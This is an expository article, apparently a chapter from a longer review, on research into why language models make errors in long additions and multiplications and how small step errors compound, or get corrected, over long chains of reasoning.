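In a *misalignment error*, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. The sum 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. If the first number shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum with a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

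| Model | Share of wrong answers that fit either pattern | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | one |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to three |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to three |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to three |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | one |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | one |

These figures are shares of each model's mistakes, so they don't measure how many mistakes it made. Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close-carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 made mostly misalignment errors. Some models also produced runaway answers, occasionally thousands of digits long.

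How a model splits numbers into tokens affects the misalignment errors. GPT-5's tokeniser splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left and puts any remaining digits in a shorter final token, so a ten-digit number becomes three groups of three and a single digit. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token. The misalignment rates of GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 rose and fell with number length in a three-digit cycle, but those of the three models with one-digit tokens did not.

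The size of the slip supports the same explanation. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often slipped by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, which in each case is the width of one full token. The models with one-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens aren't worse in general. Bie and colleagues suggest that mixing tokens of different lengths may cause the errors.

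Close-carry errors follow a simple formula. Suppose a sum contains n close carries, meaning columns that add up to 9 or 10, and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the rest. It then gets them all right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p = 0.02, independently of the others, and a sum has n = 15 close carries, the chance of getting them all right is 0.98¹⁵, or about 0.74. The model would fail on about a quarter of such sums.

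To test the formula, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They chose p for each model to match its overall error rate, then looked at where the first error fell. If errors are independent, the chance of exactly i correct close carries before the first mistake is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The results often fit this prediction well, and the fit was best for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, near the units end of the number.

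Across many sums, errors in which the model ranks a wrong token first can look independent, because different digits cause errors in different places. Rerunning any one of those sums with greedy decoding would still produce the same error every time.

Results for newer models come mostly from multiplication. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) reports that most models now solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but five-digit multiplication is still too hard for leading models to do this way. Models have also produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out in *Close enough?*, so weakness at direct arithmetic is a poor guide to a model's overall mathematical ability.

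*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy depends strongly on the total number of digits in the two numbers multiplied by the number of non-zero digits. By this measure, 4,007 × 3,002 scores 8 × 4 = 32, while 4,687 × 3,952, which has the same number of digits, scores 8 × 8 = 64.

Carries don't explain every error in addition, either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026) covers models at several stages of training and combines direct answers with free chains of thought. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, but among sums of equal length it didn't fall steadily as the longest run of carries grew.

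### What happens inside the model

Several research groups have looked inside small open models to see how a wrong digit gets the highest score. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models and worked through 226 − 68 in Llama-3-8B. They found that many separate *neurons*, the small units that make up most of the network, each apply a rough rule, and they found nothing like the column method that children learn at school.

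One neuron activates for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the number tokens in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. The correct answer, 158, fits many of these patterns, so its score receives many small increases and usually ends up the highest.

To check that the rules produce the model's answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that applied a given rule. On problems that fit the rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most correct answers.

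They then compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems matched more rules on average, but the neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score. The difference and the sample were both small, but the result is consistent with a wrong number getting enough partial support to score higher than the right one.

All the answers in that study fitted into a single token. For longer answers, the model also needs some way to anticipate carries. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look just one column ahead. Let t be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right. When a model adds two numbers, the carry that this column receives is either 0 or 1, so the carry it passes on is one of two values:

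⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + 1) / 10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. If t is 13, both values are 1 and the rule gives a definite answer. If t is 9, the values are 0 and 1, and the rule doesn't determine which is correct. The rule uses only 4 + 5 = 9 from the tens column for both 347 + 152 and 348 + 152, so it can't distinguish a sum of 499 from a sum of 500.

Baeumel and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at a temperature of 0.1. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read digits from a model's internal activity. While Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B were writing the hundreds digit, the probes recovered the units digit less than 24% of the time. The models seemed to have little information about the units column, which decides between 499 and 500.

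The errors occurred where the rule predicts. Mistral wrote the correct first digit in 71% to 77% of sums whose tens digits add up to 9, and Gemma in 81% to 86%. On other sums, both models were right at least 99% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on sums whose tens digits add up to 9, so the rule predicts where errors occur better than it predicts how many occur.

Baeumel and colleagues also say that the rule's overall prediction, 97.4% of first digits correct, almost exactly matches their measurements. That calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 occurs more often than 1 time in 19, and the prediction drops to 95%. The measured figures ranged from 94.6% to 98.0%, depending on the model and whether the prompt included an example.

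Llama-3-8B handled three-digit answers well, which it writes as one token. With six-digit sums, its accuracy dropped at the last digit of the first token when the carry started two columns away, as the rule predicts. Accuracy fell much further when there were more numbers to add, because the carry can then be 2, 3 or more and there are more column sums for which the rule can't determine the carry. Without an example in the prompt, Llama got 99% of sums right with two numbers, 60% with four and 11% with six.

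### Carries that nearly happen

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a more graded account in *The Shape of Addition*. They used greedy decoding throughout, so their results concern errors in which the wrong token ranked first. In one example, a model asked to add 651,507,672,825, 369,229,089,834 and 294,552,136,401 wrote 1,315,289,000,060 instead of 1,315,288,899,060.

The last six digits of the three numbers add up to 899,060, about 10% short of the million needed for a carry. The model added one to the next digit as though the sum had passed a million. It then wrote 000060 as the last six digits of its answer, which fits the mistaken carry better than the actual sum.

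Wen and colleagues describe how close a sum is to a carry with the *carry potential*, which is the sum of everything to the right of a column, written as a decimal fraction of one unit in that column. For the hundreds digit of 347 + 152, 47 + 52 = 99, so the potential is 0.99. For 348 + 152, it is 1.00. The true carry is the whole-number part, 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Their hypothesis is that the model holds an imprecise version of this potential and rounds it down. If the imprecision follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong carry is

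Q(δ / σ) + Q((1 − δ) / σ)

where δ is the part of the potential after the decimal point, and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Errors should be common when the potential is close to a whole number and rare halfway between.

Wen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 problems in which the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers. The error rate did rise sharply when the potential was near a whole number, and the best fit gave σ ≈ 0.05. With that σ, a potential of 0.99 leads to a wrong carry 42% of the time, and a potential of 0.50 practically never does. σ rose to 0.12 with four numbers to add and to 0.25 with five. At 0.25, even a potential of 0.50 would produce a wrong carry about 5% of the time.

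This imprecision, which they call "noise", comes from the network's own calculation and not from random sampling, so a greedy run repeats it. At the digit position they studied most closely, 93% of the 705 errors were off by one, which is what a wrong carry produces.

Researchers can sometimes recover the correct digit from a model that has just written a wrong one. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the sum of the current column and another to read the carry potential. When the written digit disagreed with both, they replaced it. This repaired 30% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits and left 98% of its correct ones unchanged, raising the share of fully correct sums from 28.1% to 32.4%. They take this as proof that the model keeps the correct information internally, though the method found no correction for most of the wrong digits.

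The carry probe was weaker than the column-sum probe. Digit accuracy reached 96.0% when the researchers combined the true carry with the probe's column sum, but only 90.5% when they combined the true column sum with the probe's carry. Telling the model about its mistake worked much less well than changing the digit directly. When told that the step looked incorrect and should be redone, Qwen3-4B corrected fewer than 0.1% of its wrong digits, and Gemma-3-4B, another small model, corrected 18%.

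This account doesn't extend to multiplication. In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues ran five small models on 16,991 products, again with greedy decoding. For two-digit products, the formula predicted Qwen3.5-2B's errors worse than a flat line would. In long multiplication, each column combines several partial products, and the carries can be much larger. In 99 × 99, for example, the tens column produces a carry of 17.

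They found a different pattern in Qwen3.5-2B. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was usually odd if the correct one was odd and even if the correct one was even. If the correct answer is 1,692, a typical mistake would be 1,672, where 7 replaces 9. This held for 92.7% of 3,542 wrong tens digits. Four of the nine possible wrong digits match the correct one this way, so picking a wrong digit at random would produce a match 44.4% of the time. In the highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one, as in addition.

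Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than it tracks the digit itself. But they examined only the model's answers, not its internal activity. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68% and 70%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. The Llama and Gemma models got fewer than 30% of the products right, so they may have been close to guessing on the harder ones.

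### Changing the order of the digits

If carries cause trouble because the model writes the leading digit too early, the same model should do better when it can fill in the units digit first. This is hard to test with ordinary language models because they write from left to right. A *masked diffusion model* starts with the whole answer blank and can fill in the positions in any order. The usual procedure fills in whichever token the model is most confident about, then recalculates.

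In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) gave one such model, LLaDA-8B Base, 200 sums of 32-digit numbers. Each sum had 28 columns in a row where each column's digits added to 9, so a carry, or the lack of one, had to pass through all of them. They changed only the order in which the model filled in its answer.

| Order of filling | Failed sums |
|---|---|
| Units digit first | 0% |
| Most confident digit first | 8.5% |
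| Random order | 51.5% |

Working from the units makes each step small. If a column's digits add up to 9 and its answer digit is 0, the column must have received a carry and passed one on. The model can get this from the digit it just wrote, without following the run back to its start. Units-first order was nearly as good on the other sets, with at most one failure in 200.

When the model filled in its most confident digits first, 15 of the 17 failed answers had a wrong digit immediately to the left of the run. The model had given these wrong digits an average probability of 0.96 while about half of the run was still blank. These were ranked-first errors, and sampling from the same probabilities at T = 1 would repeat them about 96% of the time, so a higher temperature would hardly help. Filling in the missing digits first did help, with no change to the model's parameters.

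### Written working and code tools

An ordinary language model can't fill in its answer from the right, but it can write out the columns from the right before it gives the answer:

8 + 2 = 10, write 0, carry 1

4 + 5 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1

3 + 1 + 1 = 5, write 5

The answer is 500.

Each line needs only one column and a carry that is already in the text, and the last line only needs copying. In a chain of thought, models usually write "348 + 152 = 500" as a single step instead, so they have the same problem as when a prompt asks for just the answer. The numbers in most word problems are short, though, so such steps fail much less often than the long sums in *AI-rithmetic*.

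Writing out the working helps only if each step is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (October 2026) describes a model of about 10.6 million parameters that learned to split 983 × 43 into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3) and work out the six partial products, from 900 × 40 = 36,000 down to 3 × 3 = 9. In the examples inspected, it got the single-digit products and the zeros right, but it scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication.

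The model failed on the last line, where the format required it to add all the partial products (up to nine) at once. It could add two numbers almost perfectly, so a running total would have worked better (36,000 + 2,700 = 38,700, then 38,700 + 3,200 = 41,900, and so on to 42,269).

Rows of dots didn't help in Wei and colleagues' 2022 experiment, but newer models may benefit from extra tokens that contain no working. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that filler tokens improved Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy at four-digit multiplication. These tokens allow more computation, but they don't record a carry in the text for later steps to use.

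A code tool does the arithmetic for the model. The model writes a short program, a computer runs it, and the exact result goes back into the model's text. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with such a tool on the same 10,000 sums. It usually wrote a few lines of Python, and it was the only system whose accuracy didn't drop sharply as the numbers grew.

The model still made some mistakes. Sometimes it didn't use the tool and wrote the answer directly. At other times the program returned the correct total, but the model miscopied the 75-digit number, which it still had to write token by token.

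The prompts in that test stated which two numbers to add. In a word problem, the model also has to decide what to calculate, and a code tool can't correct that choice. If the model misreads the cafeteria problem and enters 23 + 20 + 6, Python will add them correctly and return 49.

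## How small step errors add up over a long chain

The simplest way to estimate how step errors add up rests on three assumptions. The model gets every step right with the same probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and the model never repairs an error. The probabilities multiply, as they did for close carries in long additions, so a chain of n steps is right with probability

pⁿ

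To find the length at which the success rate has dropped to s, set pⁿ = s and solve for n:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above and allows a chain about ten times as long. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look tiny on a test of single steps.

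At temperature zero, every run of a question gives the same chain, so pⁿ is the share of n-step questions whose chains contain no errors.

### LeCun's argument

The best-known version of this calculation is in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), a lecture Yann LeCun gave at MIT while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun applied the calculation to tokens. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He concluded that language models that write one token at a time are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2025.

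With e = 0.01, half of all answers would go wrong within 69 tokens, or about 50 words. For a chain of 5,000 tokens to be right half the time, e would have to be about one in 7,200. Reasoning models reach right answers after thousands of tokens, so either e is very small or the formula doesn't describe them.

Part of the argument holds for any program that writes text. Let e₁ be the chance that the first token leaves the set of correct answers, e₂ the chance that the second does if the first hasn't, and so on. The probability of a correct answer is then exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), whether or not errors are independent. The formula also assumes that all these chances are equal. If they instead shrink fast enough as the text goes on, the product never gets close to zero.

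A false step doesn't necessarily put a chain "outside the set of correct answers". A chain that contains "23 − 20 = 4" can still end correctly if the model later redoes the subtraction correctly. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions to test: a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery.

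### A running sum with nothing to plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the right replies are 88 and then 57. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge and the list of words supplies the plan, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

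The team tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 100 sequences of words each. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its sequences. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to reach that point. Reaching it by turn 15 corresponds to an average step accuracy of about 95.5%.

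The first turn is easier than the rest because the total starts at 0, so the reply is just the number in the dictionary. This explains some of the gap. But Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn on its own, counting it as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still kept falling over later turns by this measure.

The models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number.

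Most of these runs used a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the test at temperature 0, they saw the same trends, so random draws don't explain the decline.

### What happens after the first mistake

Accuracy could fall because the text gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with ones they wrote themselves, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier reply is correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn comes from length. Any further drop as the share of wrong replies rises comes from the errors.

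Both effects appeared. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so increasing model size had mostly removed the effect of length. Their accuracy still dropped as more of the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They explain it by saying that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a transcript full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) had already suggested a similar effect for the digits of a single number.

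Reasoning models were largely unaffected. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier reply was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help because the model then works out each new turn afresh. Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

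This result is about mistakes in earlier replies. A false step inside a single chain of thought stays in the text, but the experiment doesn't measure how much harm it does there.

A model can also carry a wrong value forward without making any new errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) ran Qwen3-8B at temperature 0, without reasoning, on a task in which it numbered each record it processed. Around step 100, Serval replaced the model's latest number with one that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later, adding 1 correctly each time. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, all 20 runs returned to that count within two steps.

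Without added text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in every run. The error rate of an easy step can therefore depend heavily on the text around it.

In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, wrote down a simple formula for errors that carry over through the text. Let q̄ be the chance of an error at a step when everything before it is right, and let c measure how much earlier errors add to that chance. The overall chance of an error at step t is then

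qₜ ≈ q̄ + c(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₜ₋₁)

Each step adds one more term to the sum, so qₜ₊₁ is (1 + c) times qₜ, and

qₜ ≈ q̄(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

If q̄ is 0.001 and c is 0.02, the error rate doubles about every 35 steps. Over 100 steps, the expected number of errors is 0.31, compared with 0.10 if the rate stayed constant. Liu and colleagues say they did not fit these parameters to their data. They call the formula a qualitative approximation, which breaks down once the predicted probabilities reach 1.

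Under this formula, self-conditioning has no effect until the first error, so the chance of an error-free chain is still (1 − q̄)ⁿ, or 90% for 100 steps in this example. Self-conditioning therefore can't explain why Qwen3-32B made its first mistake so early, but it does make further errors more likely after that.

### How many steps reasoning models managed

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, got beyond six words. Reasoning models did far better. The last column of the table shows the error rate per step that pⁿ would imply.

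| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

This test scored only the final total, so a model could also succeed by making mistakes and fixing them. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

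Newer models still score lower on longer tasks of other kinds. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The drop was smallest when the same model worked inside OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a test of simulated scientific research, a strong model solved most single questions but only 8 of 14 eight-stage investigations. The benchmark's reference solver completed 13. If the stages were independent and equally hard, the model's 8 out of 14 would mean about 93% accuracy per stage.

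### The shape of the curve

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the exponential curve directly. The study gave GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models three tasks that repeat one operation many times. The models had to replace every letter in a string with the next one, add long integers, and multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever the developer allowed it, and usually posed 100 problems at each length.

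A constant error rate failed to fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed close to perfect at short lengths and then collapsed faster than an exponential would. The collapse came at a length of 7 in the worst case and 344 in the best. Hou and colleagues describe it with

accuracy = exp(−β₀ n αⁿ⁻¹)

Here β₀ is a small starting error rate and α measures how fast it grows with length. With α = 1, this is ordinary exponential decay. The fitted values of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10.

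Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits badly, using 200,000 prompts, eight tasks and three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1). They propose that small inaccuracies build up in attention, the part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to use. The model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions q in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

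accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r n²))

The next table compares the three curves, with parameters chosen so that each gives 50% at a length of 100. The middle column uses α = 1.03.

| Length | Constant error rate | Hou and colleagues | Raju and Netrapalli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 92% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 0% | 16% |
| 800 | 0.4% | 0% | 1.1% |

Both newer formulas predict that accuracy stays high for longer than under pⁿ and then drops more steeply, but only Raju and Netrapalli's curve ends in a long tail. The exact shape remains unsettled, as Hou and colleagues found that three other formulas described their results about as well as their own. Raju and Netrapalli's formula failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it fitted once the prompt prescribed a digit-by-digit method. They suspect that without this instruction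 the model uses different methods for different lengths.

Hou and colleagues conclude that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but their curves have another possible explanation. If longer problems make every step a little harder, accuracy would collapse in the same way even if no error caused another.

These tasks all repeat one operation many times, unlike most word problems or proofs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks for AI agents, concludes that no theory can yet predict how performance declines with length.

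### Why long chains can beat the formula

When some questions are harder than others, the overall success rate falls more slowly than pⁿ. Suppose the model has a step accuracy of 0.999 on half the questions and 0.981 on the other half, for an average of 0.99. At 300 steps, it succeeds on 74% of the first half and 0.3% of the second, or 37% overall, while pⁿ with p = 0.99 gives 5%. Most of the long chains that succeed are on the easier questions.

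Steps within one chain also differ in difficulty. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun that only a few *key tokens* carry most of the risk, while grammar and context nearly fix the rest. With k key tokens among n, they estimate the chance of a correct text as

(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two kinds of token. If a 1,000-token chain has 50 key tokens with a 1% error rate and the other tokens are safe, it succeeds 61% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had that error rate, it would succeed about 0.004% of the time.

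The argument depends on how the number of key tokens, k, grows with the length of the text, n. If key tokens are a fixed share of the text, the chance of success still falls exponentially, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that k grows more slowly than n and may even stop growing. That seems doubtful for a long calculation, in which every new line adds a digit that can be wrong. They also say that their model combines other people's results and that nobody has yet measured its quantities together on one benchmark.

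Repair changes the curve the most. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which a chain is either on track or off track and can move both ways. Suppose a chain on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a chain off track recovers with probability r. In the long run, the share of chains on track settles at

r / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, this is 95% at any length, whereas 0.99ⁿ approaches zero as n grows. Miranda hasn't yet reported a fit to real data, and r probably varies a great deal between tasks. In Serval's counting test without reminders, r was zero over the steps measured.

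### Checks, votes and retries

Redundancy can also lower each step's error rate. Liu and colleagues describe MAKER, a 2025 system that splits a long task into tiny steps and has the model vote on each one. The MAKER paper reports a million steps without an error. MAKER's guarantee depends on the model being right more than half the time at each step. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, more votes make it more likely to win. On the running sum, Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped Gemma 3 12B only slightly, and much less than written reasoning did.

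Liu and colleagues prove a bound for a different procedure, in which a checker accepts or rejects each step and the model gets up to R attempts at it. Let ρ be the highest chance that the checker rejects an attempt, and α the highest chance that a step it accepts is wrong. A chain of N steps is then entirely correct with probability at least

[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

For 100 steps, with ρ = 0.5, R = 12 and α = 0.0002, the bound is about 95.7%. It has the same form as pⁿ, but p is now the accuracy after checking. Allowing more attempts makes the model less likely to run out of them, but it doesn't reduce α. Longer chains therefore need a more accurate checker or a model that makes fewer mistakes. Liu and colleagues' experiments don't test this bound, which assumes independent attempts.

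In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims to prove that a model's layer count and width set a much stricter limit on reasoning depth, which no training can raise. Guo puts this limit at 19 to 31 steps for 12 model designs. GPT-5's 2,176 steps show that any such limit can apply only to some kinds of written step.

Whether a retry helps also depends on the temperature. Greedy decoding would repeat the rejected step, so ρ is 1 wherever the first attempt fails, and the bound gives no guarantee. To get a different attempt, the system has to sample at a higher temperature or change the text, for example by adding the checker's feedback.

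## Whether a wrong step reaches the final answer

Most chains run without a checker, so how much harm a false step does depends on what the model writes next. For example, a model that has just written "23 − 20 = 4" while working on the cafeteria problem can continue in three ways.

| Next text | Answer | What the model did with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 | Took it up |
| 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | Ignored it |
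| Wait, 23 − 20 is 3, so 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | Noticed and corrected it |

If the model uses the 4 in the next sum, the final answer is wrong. But the question is still in the text, so the model can also work out 23 − 20 again as it writes that sum, whether or not it mentions the mistake.

Researchers plant errors in chains to find out how often a wrong step reaches the final answer. In an early example, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut chains short and inserted mistakes to test how much the answers depended on the written steps.

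### Planting one error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in chains written by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model from 2024. They took questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and kept the 7,691 that Gemma answered correctly in at least three steps. In each chain they changed one step, deleted everything after it and had Gemma continue with greedy decoding. They repeated this with different edits at different positions to produce 21,238 continuations.

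On GSM8K, the researchers changed a number or swapped an operator. For example, if a line said that someone with 5 apples bought 3 more and had 8, they changed it to say that she bought 7 more and had 12. On the other two tests, they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

| Test | Accuracy without edits | Ignored | Corrected | Taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
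| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column counts every continuation that ended in a wrong answer. Without the edit, greedy decoding would have repeated the original chain and its right answer, so the edit caused these failures, except for some that were scoring mistakes.

Gemma followed more of the inserted errors on the tests it found harder, but those tests also had a different type of edit. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of edit type, Jia and Mu swapped the types between tests. False statements inserted into GSM8K solutions led to a wrong answer in only 6.5% of 5,400 continuations. Changed numbers in multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task, led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of 939 continuations. The size of the change hardly mattered. Adding just 1 to a number in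 the multistep problems produced a wrong answer 68.1% of the time.

They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of edit, with difficulty accounting for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains. But the kind of edit mattered a lot on multistep arithmetic, where changed numbers propagated in 64.5% of continuations and false statements in 18.6%. A likely reason is that Gemma can redo the short sums in a GSM8K problem without its written working, while in a long calculation it needs the intermediate results and has to use whatever number the text contains.

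The MMLU results isolate the effect of difficulty better, because all the subjects share the same question format and set of edits. The share of errors that Gemma adopted ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, to over 50% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was less accurate than Gemma on all three tests, adopted a larger share of the errors: 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, adopted only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%.

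The reasoning model's rates may be low partly because Jia and Mu edited the steps it wrote after its thinking text, when it had usually already settled on an answer. An error in the thinking text might change the final answer more often, although *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models still often gave the right answer when errors were planted there. The DeepSeek model also solved only 38.5% of GSM8K, compared with about 85% in public benchmarks. Jia and Mu suspect that greedy decoding lowered the score, since the public figures use a temperature of 0.6, but they report no run at 0.6 to confirm it.

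Errors planted early did more harm. Across three tests, Gemma adopted 33.5% of the errors planted a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% of those halfway and 22.5% of those three-quarters through. More steps can build on an early error, and a late one may come after the model has settled on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, internal activity often indicated the final answer before the chain stated it.

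The position effect may not hold everywhere. Among edits with three or four steps left, late ones did about as much harm as early ones (30.6% against 29.4%), partly because many of those chains came from BIG-Bench Hard. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), which also planted errors at chosen positions, argues that chains are more fragile in their late stages.

### Ignored or corrected

When a model writes "3 + 6 = 9" straight after "23 − 20 = 4", readers can't tell from the text whether it rejected the 4 or never used it. Jia and Mu had another model, Claude Haiku, sort the unclear cases. Their instructions let it count using the correct value without comment as a correction. Under a stricter instruction, the same continuation counts as ignoring the error.

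They then had the 15,336 continuations with right answers judged again under four versions of the instructions. The share counted as "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The share taken up stayed the same, because it depends only on the final answer.

Two people also labelled 500 of the continuations by hand, and they agreed with each other on 97.4%. Of 119 continuations that the study had labelled "corrected", they labelled 86 "ignored". Open correction is therefore rarer than the table suggests, at least for Gemma.

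The hand labels also suggest that the 40.9% figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. The scoring program had misread some right answers that were a word or a letter. In a random sample, it counted 11 of 25 BIG-Bench Hard continuations as wrong, while the two people counted 6. They counted 4 of 27 as wrong for MMLU and none of 8 for GSM8K, so BIG-Bench Hard still has the highest error rate, followed by MMLU and then GSM8K. The misreading doesn't affect multistep arithmetic, where the answers are whole numbers.

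### A model's own errors

All these errors were in chains that the model had originally got right, so it could evidently do the step correctly. But when a model makes its own error by ranking a wrong digit first, it may do so again when it redoes the sum.

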